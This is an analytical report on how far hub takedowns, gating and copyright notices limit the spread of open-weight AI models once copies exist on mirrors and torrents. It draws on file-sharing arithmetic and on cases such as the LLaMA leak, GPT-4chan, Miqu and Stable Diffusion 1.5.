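# Torrents, mirrors and alternative hubs: how far platform controls limit the spread of open-weight AI models

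## How open weights are published, copied and removed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its trained numbers, called weights, as files that anyone can download and run. Most people download them from a hub, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face is the largest hub, Civitai specialises in image models, and Alibaba runs ModelScope in China. Because so many downloads pass through so few sites, hubs look like a natural place to enforce rules on which models may circulate. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, likens them to app stores and calls them gatekeepers. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) also identified hubs as a possible point of regulation, but found that hubs were writing their own rules with little legal guidance.

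A hub can act only on the copies on its own servers. The same files also spread by other routes, and the effect of a removal depends on who else has a copy by then.

### What a weights file contains

A model produces an answer by putting its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets them. A published model consists of these numbers plus a few small files with settings and vocabulary. Nothing in the files reports back to the developer. Anyone with the files, free software and a computer with enough memory can run the model offline.

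A model's file size is roughly its number of weights times the storage each weight takes. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 billion bytes. Pavan Madduri, an engineer writing for CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, gives the size as about 130 GB, which is the same quantity in the binary units many computers display. Larger models can take up several hundred gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights at about one byte each, so it needs nearly 700 GB.

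Users often shrink these files by quantising them, which means rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. At four bits per weight, Llama 2 70B loses some accuracy but takes up 35 to 40 GB, small enough for an expensive desktop computer. Quantising also changes the file hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so a hub that checks only for identical files will miss the quantised copy. To recognise it, the hub would need a model fingerprint, a measurement of the weights or of the model's behaviour that still identifies the model after such changes.

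An adapter is smaller still, because it holds only a correction to a larger base model. The usual kind is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If a base model contains a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million numbers, a LoRA can correct it with two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which the software multiplies together. The thin grids hold 65,536 numbers in total. A LoRA that corrects 64 such grids, a common arrangement for a language model of 7 billion weights, takes up about 8 MB, no more than a few photographs. A LoRA works only with its base model, but it can enable an image generator to draw one particular person.

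### From the developer to the user's disk

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and put the files in a Hugging Face repository, a project folder with its own web address. The repository was gated, so users had to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading the files. For the initial release, they had to apply on a Meta website, according to *Gated models*, Hugging Face's guide to the feature.

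Copies then multiplied as people with access made quantised versions and posted them from their own accounts. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, keeps a registry of ready-made files, so a user can download a copy with a single command without visiting Hugging Face. Cloud companies hold copies too. According to Exoscale's customer guide, *Deploy gated model*, the customer supplies a Hugging Face access token once, while Exoscale imports the files, and Exoscale then runs its own stored copy. A large company can hold many more copies. Madduri describes a cluster of 200 machines, each of which needs the whole model on its own disk.

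If Meta now deleted its repository, or Hugging Face disabled it, new visitors would find nothing there, and any program that fetches the model from it at each start would fail. The quantised copies on Hugging Face would stay up until someone found and removed them one by one. Ollama would decide whether to keep the model in its registry, and Exoscale whether to keep it on its servers, but nobody could recall the files on users' disks.

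Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), a user who makes a repository public grants every other user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute its contents through the hub's services. This applies in addition to any licence the model carries. When someone closes an account, the company tries to delete that person's repositories within 90 days, but not the copies that other users have made.

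### Re-uploads, mirrors and torrents

A re-upload is a copy that someone other than the original publisher posts, on the same hub or another. The new account holder and the site hosting the copy control it, and the original developer can only ask them to take it down. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described an organised effort by users to move models to Hugging Face after Civitai had banned them.

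A mirror is a site whose operator systematically copies files from another site and keeps them available, sometimes to give users in another country a faster connection and sometimes to preserve files the original site may delete. The operator controls the mirror, subject to the law where its servers are located. An archive index lists models and links to copies stored elsewhere, so closing it makes the copies harder to find but doesn't remove them.

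Torrents let people share a file without relying on a single host. The person who creates a torrent uses software that splits the file into pieces and lists a hash for each one. A downloader's computer gets pieces from other computers, checks each piece against the list and starts uploading pieces to others before its own download is complete. A computer that has the whole file and uploads it is called a seeder, and all the computers sharing a torrent at a given moment are its swarm.

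A newcomer needs only a magnet link to join a swarm. The link is a line of text that contains the hash of the list. The newcomer's software looks up that hash in a directory spread across many users' computers, finds members of the swarm and gets the list from them. No website has to store the model, or even the list. A site can delete a magnet link, but the text is short enough to share in a social media post or an email.

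Each seeder controls only their own copy, not the whole torrent. This makes a torrent hard to shut down but also fragile, because it stops working when the last seeder goes offline unless the remaining members together hold every piece. The technique itself is legitimate. Madduri recommends a private version called Dragonfly to companies that would otherwise download the same 130 GB from a hub 200 times.

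### What a hub can do about a model

Hugging Face's content policy requires users, before they upload a model, to take steps against the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The version now in force is dated April 10, 2025, but that date may be misleading, because eSafety announced the requirement as new in November 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by a service that archives companies' terms, last captured this version on October 21, 2026.

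The company lists its possible responses in a clause that ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* quotes in full. It can:

- ask the uploader to cooperate or to change the content;
- unrank the content, which makes it less prominent on the site without deleting it;
- add a "Not for All Audiences" tag;
- remove the content or disable access to it;
- restrict interactions;
- suspend or close the account, which takes down everything else that the user hosts there as well.

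The clause takes effect after staff have received and reviewed a report. To enforce a rule that models must pass a test before release, a hub would have to refuse untested files at upload. Hugging Face could do this, since its terms allow it to remove content at its sole discretion. But its published procedure covers models that are already online, and people can copy a model as soon as it is posted.

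Gating works differently because the hub supplies the tool, but the model's author decides whether to use it. By default, users get access automatically once they agree to share their username and email address. An author can switch to manual approval, ask for more details such as employer and country, reject applicants, and revoke an approved user's access at any time without notice. An author can also block visitors from the European Union, whom Hugging Face identifies by IP address.

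All of this applies to only one repository. In a November 2024 thread on the company's forum, *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, one user had waited some time for access to newer Llama models, and another pointed out that third parties had posted the same models without a gate. Meta's gate had done little more than delay the first user. It may be a greater obstacle for people who do not know that other copies exist, or who need to show their employer that they got the files from Meta.

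To report a model on Hugging Face, a user picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working, or other) and writes a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion on the model's page, whereas a report about a comment goes to the moderation team. The uploader and others can reply to a public report, but anyone watching the page also learns that the model may soon disappear and has time to save a copy.

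Hugging Face has used these powers more firmly in some cases than in others. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board and uploaded it as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Gorwa and Veale recount that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, stepped in after three days and first proposed to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let visitors try or deploy it with a click. Staff later blocked all access. Three years later, when the company had a written policy, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that it had removed some, but not all, of the models that Transformer's journalists had sent it links to.

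### Copyright, house rules and government orders

A hub may remove a model because a rights holder complains, the model breaks the hub's rules, or a government requires it. The reason affects how long the removal lasts and how widely it applies.

A copyright claimant starts by sending Hugging Face a takedown notice. Under the clause in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, which follows the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, Hugging Face checks that the notice meets the legal requirements and is not abusive, then informs the uploader and disables the content. If the uploader sends a valid counter-notice, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action, and otherwise the model can go back up. A model whose uploader objects may therefore be offline for only a few weeks, unless the claimant is willing to sue. Copyright is also a poor tool against a model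 that its developer released under a permissive licence, because a takedown requires a rights holder who wants to enforce their rights. Hugging Face publishes the notices it receives, so outsiders can see who complained about what.

A hub has more freedom when it enforces its own rules. Hugging Face's bans include sexual content involving minors, non-consensual sexual content and the exposure of private information, according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, and the company also reserves the right to moderate models outside the listed categories. Uploaders can complain by email, but ConductAtlas found no fixed notice period before a suspension and no deadline for an answer. A removal under these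 rules can last indefinitely, but it applies only to Hugging Face, and a hub with different rules may accept the same file the same day.

A government can overrule both the uploader and the hub, though usually only within its own territory. In September 2025 eSafety, the Australian regulator, formally warned a British company whose three "nudify" services, which make fake nude images of real people, drew about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. The company responded by withdrawing access in Australia. The regulator also got Hugging Face to change its terms for all account holders, rather than delete a particular model. Hugging Face must now enforce those terms when it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if a company fails to comply with the underlying standards. eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) lists other duties that a "model distribution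 platform" may face, including providing tools for user reports and systems to deter people from storing or sharing illegal material. These duties fall on a company that Australia can fine, and a person seeding a torrent from home in another country has little reason to consider them.

### The size and future ownership of Hugging Face

Decisions by Hugging Face affect many people. The platform has more than 18 million users, over 3 million models and more than 200,000 companies, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave these figures on September 3, 2026, when he announced an agreement to buy the hub for $12.93 billion.

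Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* reported on December 4, 2026, that the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. Huang's departure from Nvidia on November 12 had put the plan in some doubt, but the board reinstated him and he returned to work on December 1. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

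Huang has promised that the hub will stay open to models from every developer and will not favour Nvidia's chips. He said Nvidia could help improve safety, among other things, but announced no change to the hub's rules on removal. He has also publicly opposed tight limits on open weights. In July he shared a letter from 25 companies, including Hugging Face, that urged the US government not to restrict such models unduly, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). A government that wanted to enforce release rules through the largest hub would probably depend on an owner who had argued against strict rules.

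Even an owner willing to remove a model would control only some of the copies. A student who follows a link to a deleted repository may give up. A company with the model on its own servers may not notice the deletion for months, while a determined user may spend an evening looking for another copy and then have to decide whether to trust a file from a stranger. Measuring the effect of a platform's action against a model therefore means asking who loses access, for how long, and how much difficulty this causes them.

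## Why copies are hard to remove: the arithmetic of file sharing

After a hub removes a model, people can still get it if someone has a copy and enough bandwidth to share it. Simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how easy those conditions are to meet.

### How fast a model can spread

When a single server sends a file to many people, its own connection is usually the bottleneck. Let F be the size of the file, N the number of users who want it, u_s the server's upload speed and d_min the download speed of the user with the slowest connection. The server has to send N complete copies, which takes at least NF/u_s. The slowest user needs at least F/d_min to receive one. Delivery to everyone therefore takes at least the larger of these two times:

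max(NF/u_s, F/d_min)

In a torrent swarm, users also upload to one another. The source has to send each piece only once, which takes at least F/u_s, and the slowest user still needs F/d_min. The swarm as a whole still has to send N copies, but it can now combine the source's upload speed with that of every user. If u_i is the upload speed of user i, the minimum is the largest of three times:

max(F/u_s, F/d_min, NF/(u_s + sum of all u_i))

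Kumar and Ross (2006) showed in *Peer-Assisted File Distribution* that a swarm can reach this minimum if users pass on data as soon as they receive it.

Suppose 1,000 people want a model of 281 GB, which is less than half the size of DeepSeek-V3. Each has a home connection that downloads at 200 Mbit/s and uploads at 20 Mbit/s, and the source uploads at 1 Gbit/s. The file contains 2,248 gigabits, so the source alone would need 2,248,000 seconds, or about 26 days, to send 1,000 copies. In a swarm, the users also upload to each other, which adds 20 Gbit/s to the source's 1 Gbit/s and cuts the minimum time to about 30 hours. The table gives the minimum times for this case and two others.

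| Source's upload speed | Users | Source alone | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1,000 | 26 days | 30 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 10,000 | 260 days | 31 hours |
| 20 Mbit/s | 1,000 | 3.6 years | 31 hours |

With ten times as many users, the swarm takes only about an hour longer, because each newcomer adds upload capacity. In the last row, the source is an ordinary home connection, so someone banned from a hub could, in principle, supply 1,000 people from home in little more than a day. A hub could match the swarm with a 21 Gbit/s connection, so torrents are not necessarily faster, but they let a publisher do without a hub.

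Much of the speed comes from splitting the file. Suppose the source and all 1,000 users upload at 20 Mbit/s, and each needs 31 hours to send one copy. If they could pass on only complete copies, the number of people with the file would double every 31 hours, and reaching everyone would take ten rounds, or 13 days. In *Optimal Scheduling of Peer-to-Peer File Dissemination*, Mundinger, Weber and Weiss (2006) proved that splitting the file into M pieces cuts the minimum to 1 + ⌊log₂ N⌋/M rounds, where N is the number of users and ⌊log₂ N⌋ is the number of doublings, rounded down. With 1,000 users and 1,000 pieces, that is only about 17 minutes longer than the 31 hours needed to send one copy. They also found that when users pick pieces and partners at random, the expected time grows with N in much the same way, so nobody has to direct the swarm.

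All these times are minimums, because they assume that users give the swarm their full upload speed and stay until the last person has finished, which many people don't do. But if users in the first example gave only half their upload speed, the minimum would still be about 57 hours, far below 26 days.

When a company uses the same method internally, the hub's download figures can greatly understate how many machines have the model. In Madduri's example for CNCF, the hub sends about 130 GB instead of 26 TB, or roughly one copy for 200 machines. Blocking further downloads would not affect the other 199 machines.

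### The odds that a copy survives

Suppose there are n public copies of a model, and a removal campaign takes down each one with probability p. If the removals are independent, so that losing one copy doesn't change the odds for any other, all the copies disappear with probability pⁿ, and at least one survives with probability 1 - pⁿ. If p is 90%, at least one copy survives 65% of the time when there are 10 copies, and 96% of the time when there are 30.

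If one host holds all 30 copies and would delete them together, the chance of survival falls to 1 - p, or 10%, the same as for a single copy. If three hosts hold ten copies each and decide separately, it is 27%. Survival depends on how many separate decisions someone seeking removal would have to win, so an archive with hundreds of models gives them little protection if one company stores all the files.

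Engineers who design storage systems face the same problem when machines fail together. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* calls faults correlated when one causes others or when several have a common cause.

Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, tested the assumption that machines fail independently against failure records from three networks, the largest with an average of 277 machines. They concluded that this assumption "is rarely true". About 99% of the failures hit only a few machines, but the remaining 1% hit many at once and did the most to make data unavailable. They attributed some of these large failures to attacks and software bugs. For models, the equivalent would be a court order or policy change that removes copies from many accounts or hubs together.

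Nath and colleagues' results also show why complete copies are hard to eliminate. Some storage systems cut a file into 16 coded pieces, any eight of which can rebuild it. If failures were independent, this would be safer than keeping four complete copies. Under the failures they recorded, the coded pieces were about 100 times more likely than the four copies to leave the file unavailable, because one large failure could take out more than half the pieces. A file stored as complete copies stays available as long as one copy is beyond the reach of that failure.

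The formula covers only one round of removals. If nobody re-uploads the model between rounds, and a second round has the same success rate, each copy has a 1% chance of surviving both. The chance that at least one of the 30 copies is still online falls from 96% to 26%, and a third round cuts it to 3%. Under these conditions, repeated removals can eliminate a model that would probably survive a single round.

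How much fast re-uploading helps depends again on whether copies are lost independently. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems* (2010) modelled a similar race between loss and repair. When failures were independent, repairing lost data 10% faster cut unavailability by 19%. When they were correlated, even a 90% faster repair cut it by only 6%. The comparison with AI models is loose, because people also keep copies on their own disks, where no hub can delete them. A removal campaign could realistically end public access to a popular model, but not destroy every copy.

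### How torrents die

A torrent can fail without anyone removing it, because it depends on people who have the file (seeders) staying online. If each of n seeders is online for a fraction a of the time, independently of the others, at least one is online with probability 1 - (1 - a)ⁿ. When a is one half, one seeder makes the file available 50% of the time and seven make it available 99% of the time.

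In *Understanding Availability*, Bhagwan, Savage and Voelker (2003) measured how often people's computers were online in Overnet, a file-sharing network. They picked 2,400 computers at random and tried to contact each one every 20 minutes for a week. Of the 1,468 that answered at least once, half were online 30% of the time or less. If every seeder were online 30% of the time, a torrent would need 13 of them for at least one to be online 99% of the time.

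Computers in the Overnet file-sharing network came and went fairly independently of each other. For 80% of pairs, knowing that one computer was online changed the estimated chance that the other was online by no more than 20 percentage points. But Overnet's users had no common reason to leave. Seeders of an illegal model might all stop at once if police arrested one of them.

Two groups then measured torrents directly, both using new listings on Mininova, a large torrent site. For *Content Availability and Bundling in Swarming Systems* (2009), Menasche, Rocha and colleagues ran monitoring software on 300 machines for seven months from August 2008. The software joined swarms and recorded which pieces each member had, without downloading the content. Of the 45,693 swarms they followed for at least a month, fewer than 35% had a seeder throughout the first month. Over the whole study, almost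 80% of the swarms lacked a seeder 80% of the time.

In *Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability*, Kaune, Cuevas Rumin and colleagues (2010) followed 46,227 torrents and 29 million users for 38 days from December 2008, using counts from trackers, the servers that list a swarm's members. They found that 38% of torrents lost all their seeders within the first month. This is better availability than Menasche and colleagues found, perhaps partly because monitoring software that has to connect to each member misses seeders behind firewalls.

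Kaune and colleagues also studied 832 torrents in the summer of 2009, asking members every ten minutes which pieces they had. In 86% of the torrents that lost their seeders, the remaining members could not assemble a complete file. The other 14% had larger and more stable swarms. An hour before the last seeder left, these surviving torrents averaged 281 downloaders and nine copies of the rarest piece, compared with 112 downloaders and fewer than two copies in the torrents that failed.

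Many of the failures were temporary. Seeders came back in 64% of the affected torrents in the larger sample, probably because many torrent programs rejoin old swarms when they start. Gaps without a seeder lasted 43 hours on average, after which the file stayed available for about 13 hours. Three quarters of seeders stayed for less than four hours at a time. Kaune and colleagues estimated that seeding times would have to increase tenfold to reach 99% availability.

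A swarm can outlive its seeders if new downloaders arrive before the earlier ones leave. Menasche and colleagues modelled this with a formula from queueing theory. If people arrive at a rate λ and each spends a time T downloading, the file stays available for an average of

(e^(λT) - 1)/λ

The product λT is the average number of people downloading at once. Because it is in the exponent, small changes in popularity greatly change how long a swarm lasts. If a download takes 31 hours, a swarm with one new downloader a day lasts less than three days, one with five a day lasts about four months, and one with ten a day lasts more than a century.

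The last figure is not a forecast, because this version of the formula assumes that people keep arriving at the same rate and that one remaining downloader is enough to keep the file available. Kaune and colleagues found that the time between arrivals grows exponentially as a torrent ages, so a swarm that looks secure in its first week may be empty a few months later. The formula also implies that large files last longer, since people stay in the swarm longer to download them, but Kaune and colleagues found no link between file size and survival without seeders.

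Packing several files into one torrent can help keep the unpopular ones available. Menasche and colleagues found that on May 6, 2009, 62% of book torrents had no seeder, compared with only 36% of torrents that held collections of books. In one case, 23 separate collections of Garfield comics had no seeders, while a single torrent containing all of them had seven. Bundling AI models might keep obscure ones available in the same way, although fewer people have the disk space to seed several hundred gigabytes.

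The more recent *Heterogeneous download times in bandwidth-homogeneous BitTorrent swarms* (2021) measured swarms on the search site Torlock over ten days. It found that very small swarms were by far the most common, and that even swarms with fewer than five members very often had a seeder. Such a torrent works for now but may depend on one person. None of these studies looked at AI models, whose seeders may include companies and archivists with servers that run all day, so seeder counts for model torrents are a better guide to how long they last.

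### Determined and casual users

Removing copies can stop most casual users, who try only one or two obvious places, while stopping few determined users, who need just one copy and will search for it, wait for a seeder or ask a stranger. If a campaign removes each of 30 independent copies with 90% probability, a determined user who can find any surviving copy has a 96% chance of getting the model. Someone who tries a single link has a 10% chance, and someone who tries three has a 27% chance.

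Kaune and colleagues found a similar split. Of the users who joined a torrent that could not supply the complete file, 89% gave up, while the 11% who stayed eventually finished. Waiting would often have worked, but most people left when their download slowed almost to a halt. Some of them may have found the file elsewhere, so at most 89% went without it.

Determined users can also make access easier for everyone else. Biddle, England and colleagues made this argument about music, films and software in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, when people still shared them on CDs. They expected every form of copy protection to leak popular content, because some users, possibly experts, would defeat it and others would copy the result. With open weights, there is no protection to defeat. A determined user can also put a withdrawn model behind a simple website, as "nudify" services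 do with image models, so that casual users don't need the files.

Surviving copies matter more for some harms than for others. If one skilled group could use a model to help make a biological weapon, deterring thousands of casual users would do little about that risk. Fake nude images do more harm as more people make them, so a removal that stops most casual users could prevent much of the harm even if the model remains available by torrent.

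The 90% figure for p is only an illustration. The real figure depends on whether hubs look for copies and can recognise quantised or renamed ones. The number of copies depends on when the hub removes the model. A model removed within an hour may have no re-uploads yet, while one that has been popular for a year may have hundreds. Whether those copies are independent depends on who hosts them and which laws and policies the hosts share.

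The behaviour of casual users is harder to measure. If downloads from one hub fall, people may have given up, moved to another site or switched to a similar model that is still available. Only the first clearly reduces access, and the hub's own download counts can't show how many people gave up.

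## Leaked and withdrawn models: what happened after takedown

Past attempts to withdraw models show which copies disappeared and how quickly others replaced them. LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama language models, is the best-documented case.

### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. Anyone who wanted the files had to apply. Meta reviewed applications case by case and granted access only to academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society, under a noncommercial licence (Cox, *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Vice). Successful applicants received a download link.

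This procedure let Meta choose who got the first copies, but a single recipient could defeat it by leaking the model. If 1,000 people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Approving more people raises that chance and can offset the benefit of careful vetting.

Someone posted a torrent of Meta's LLaMA model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on Friday, March 3, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, but Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to Thursday evening. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and they matched. Several torrents soon circulated. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also filed a pull request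 (a formal proposal to change a project's files) on the code-sharing site GitHub, asking Meta to add a torrent link to LLaMA's own page.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the model, described the next few days in an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn (2023). He first tried the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. The files he had already received included the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently left it in by accident. The link still worked, and Meta's server was so much faster than the torrent that Presser was trying the model within about half an hour. He told everyone about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours.

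At first, Presser accepted this. Then he remembered a cloud storage service that didn't charge for downloads. Most services charge by the gigabyte, so giving a large model to the public could cost thousands of dollars. About 90 minutes after he started work, he had uploaded a full copy to the free service and changed his download script to fetch the model from there. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement. He assumed that thousands of them downloaded the model but gave no count.

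For people who followed Presser, Meta's quickest and most direct action interrupted access for about an hour and a half. The torrent was slow, and it mattered mainly because it gave the first outsiders a copy they could put on a faster server. People who would never have waited 16 hours could then get the model from an ordinary web service.

The next obstacle was hardware. Stella Biderman, who directs the research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people didn't own a computer that could run the largest LLaMA. Hardware soon became less of an obstacle, at least for the smaller versions. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the programmer Simon Willison had the 13-billion-weight version working on a laptop. Willison wrote about this on March 11, eight days after the leak, in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*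 (2023). The next day, another programmer got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer about the size of a credit card.

### What Meta's notices removed

Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its way of releasing models. Meanwhile, it started asking hosts to remove copies.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, warned users against uploading the weights and shared a notice that Meta had requested the takedown of one user's copy, which it considered an unauthorised distribution of its property. Cox described this as a GitHub notice, but Hugging Face staff had used almost the same wording in a 2022 dispute over another model, so the copy was probably on Hugging Face. Cox found the flagged repository offline. *Runaway LLaMA* also reported that users had posted the model on both GitHub and Hugging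 Face and that Meta had filed requests. Neither article gives the number of copies removed, and one confirmed removal is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The best-documented request is the copyright notice against Presser's download script, which Meta (2023) sent to GitHub on March 20 through its agent, OpSec Online. Meta asked GitHub to end access to the script and take action against Presser's account, claiming that the site was hosting or "facilitating the downloading" of Meta's material.

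GitHub published the notice the next day and disabled 403 repositories. Most were forks, which are copies that other users keep in their own accounts and that GitHub links to the original project. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of the forks and stated that all or most infringed to the same extent as the original. Because the network contained more than 100 repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all of them. This is an extreme case of copies that are not independent, since one decision removed repositories from 403 accounts. Re-uploads of a model on Hugging Face are harder to remove this way if their uploaders post them as separate projects with no link to the original.

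But GitHub's 403 repositories held only a script. The weights were on the storage service and in the torrents, which the notice didn't cover. The notice also came 17 days after the torrent appeared on 4chan, when people were already running LLaMA at home. Links to the script in old posts would no longer have worked, but anyone who already had the script could keep using it for as long as Presser's copy stayed online.

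Presser could have contested the removal with a counter-notice, but the published notice does not record whether he did. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* describes a process much like Hugging Face's. A counter-notice could have questioned whether copyright protects weights at all, since a computer calculates them from text that other people wrote. Meta would then have had to sue or let the script return. Its position was also awkward because, according to a 2024 Business Insider report cited in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, it had used copyright to protect its own model while arguing against the same law for others.

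Meta's action probably did more to restrain people who respected its licence than people who didn't. Stanford researchers had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, but withheld its weights while they talked to Meta. Willison expected LLaMA to remain mostly a demonstration that such models could run on home computers, unless Meta relaxed its terms. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to anyone malicious who looked for it.

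Meserole's remark suggests that users differ in whether they need a lawful copy, as well as in how determined they are. A company that wants to build a product needs one, and learns from a takedown notice that it doesn't have it. A spammer can ignore the notice. A copyright claim can therefore keep a model out of businesses and universities for years while the torrent remains easy to find. A safety rule is meant to do nearly the opposite, by preventing misuse without blocking legitimate use.

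### The senators' letter and Meta's later releases

On June 6, 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In the letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), they described LLaMA as available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight". They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but argued that a company can update a centralised model when people abuse it and can't do the same with one that is already public.

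The senators gave Meta until June 15 to answer a long list of questions, including how many researchers it had approved, what safeguards it had used against a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers. They also asked for any takedown notices and an account of policy changes since the leak. The answers would have helped measure the effect of the notices. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

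Days after the leak, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would not stop sharing its models. Later that year, Meta released Llama 2 to the public with gated access. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company now offers Llama 3 and Llama 4 under a community licence and has official pages on GitHub and Hugging Face.

Meta's later releases make it hard to judge how well the takedowns would have worked in the long run. Once Meta was giving away better models, few people had a reason to look for the leaked one, and Meta had less reason to pursue people who shared it. The leak may have pushed Meta towards openness, or Meta may already have been moving in that direction. Its statements in March 2023 fit the second explanation at least as well.

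### GPT-4chan: removal by the hub

The hubs responded to an objection from LLaMA's developer, but Hugging Face itself decided that people should not have the weights of GPT-4chan, a model that Yannic Kilcher trained on hateful message-board posts.

Kilcher published his video about GPT-4chan on June 3, 2022, according to The Gradient (2022). KCramer's *Decision to Post* records a thread in which users objected to Hugging Face's first plan, to leave the model's files up without the browser demo. One said the real danger was the files, which could produce abuse automatically and in bulk. Another noted that people had already downloaded the model more than a thousand times. Delangue had said that Hugging Face was working on a way to gate such models, and critics asked why the files should stay up until it was ready. The company then rushed out the gating feature and turned it on for GPT-4chan.

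Hugging Face soon replaced the gate with an indefinite block on the weights. In *Conditions for availability*, another thread on the model's page, staff explained that they could not find a licence or a form of gating that would ensure people used the model only for research. They also disclosed that Kilcher had contacted them a few weeks before the release, and said that in hindsight they should have asked him to delay it. A delay would have given Hugging Face a chance to act before anybody had a copy, although Kilcher could still have posted the files elsewhere.

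By then it was too late to stop the copying. One user wrote that he had put the files on two other sites, and others could get the model by torrent. Kilcher asked whether he could link to another source from the blocked page. A staff member thought not, since a link would defeat the purpose of the block. Later a California company wrote in the same thread that it would keep backup copies of models that hubs might consider inappropriate.

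However, the block seems to have worked on Hugging Face itself. Kilcher's profile still listed the blocked page in April 2025, and the copies that users mentioned in 2022 were all elsewhere. To get the model, a newcomer had to know that it existed, learn that copies survived and trust a stranger's file. The number who did so is unknown. The Next Web also reports more than 1,000 downloads, but only for the period before removal.

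Blocking the original model didn't prevent others from repeating the idea. By August 2026, another developer had built a similar model on a newer base and offered it on Hugging Face to researchers who could prove they were legitimate. Hugging Face had judged this kind of arrangement insufficient for the original, but this time the model's publisher controlled access.

### Miqu: a leak that the owner tolerated

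Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted an unfamiliar language model on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that the model did so well in users' tests that they began to suspect it came from Mistral, a French AI company. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mistral's strongest openly published model in most early tests.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked the model. Mistral had built this old model on Llama 2, and the leaked version was quantised and contained a watermark, a hidden pattern that can identify a copy. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch proposed an edit titled *Might consider attribution* to the model's description instead of asking for the model's removal. Users were delighted, and many asked him to publish the full-precision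 weights as well.

Someone else had already converted the quantised files back into a format that is easier to train further, though this can't restore the precision lost in quantisation. On February 7, a user reported the converted copy as stolen in the thread *Ethical issue(s)*, which appears under the name BarraHome. The same user closed the report that day, and the copy was still online in November 2024.

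Nobody tried to recall Miqu, Mistral's leaked model, so the case doesn't show that leaked models can't be recalled, although writers sometimes cite it as proof. Mistral had a newer model to sell and was getting good publicity from the old one. It also had a reputation for openness to protect, having deliberately released earlier models by torrent. A company whose best model had leaked might have acted differently.

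In both the Miqu and LLaMA leaks, the model's owner had a way to trace the source. Mistral had its watermark, and Presser thought that Meta could find its leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with the ones it had sent out. Tracing doesn't recover any copies, but it may discourage future recipients from leaking.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: deletion by the publisher

There were two attempts to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022. The first came on its release, when the New York company Runway posted the model on Hugging Face. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing power to train it, called it a leak of its intellectual property and asked for a takedown. Hugging Face left the files up. In *Legal issue(s)*, a thread on the model's page opened by a staff member under the username julien-c, it announced the request and asked both companies to explain themselves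 publicly.

Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, because the model continued earlier work under the same open licence. Stability AI withdrew its request. Hugging Face had reported the request publicly, which gave everyone time to save a copy, and one user joked about downloading the model during the dispute.

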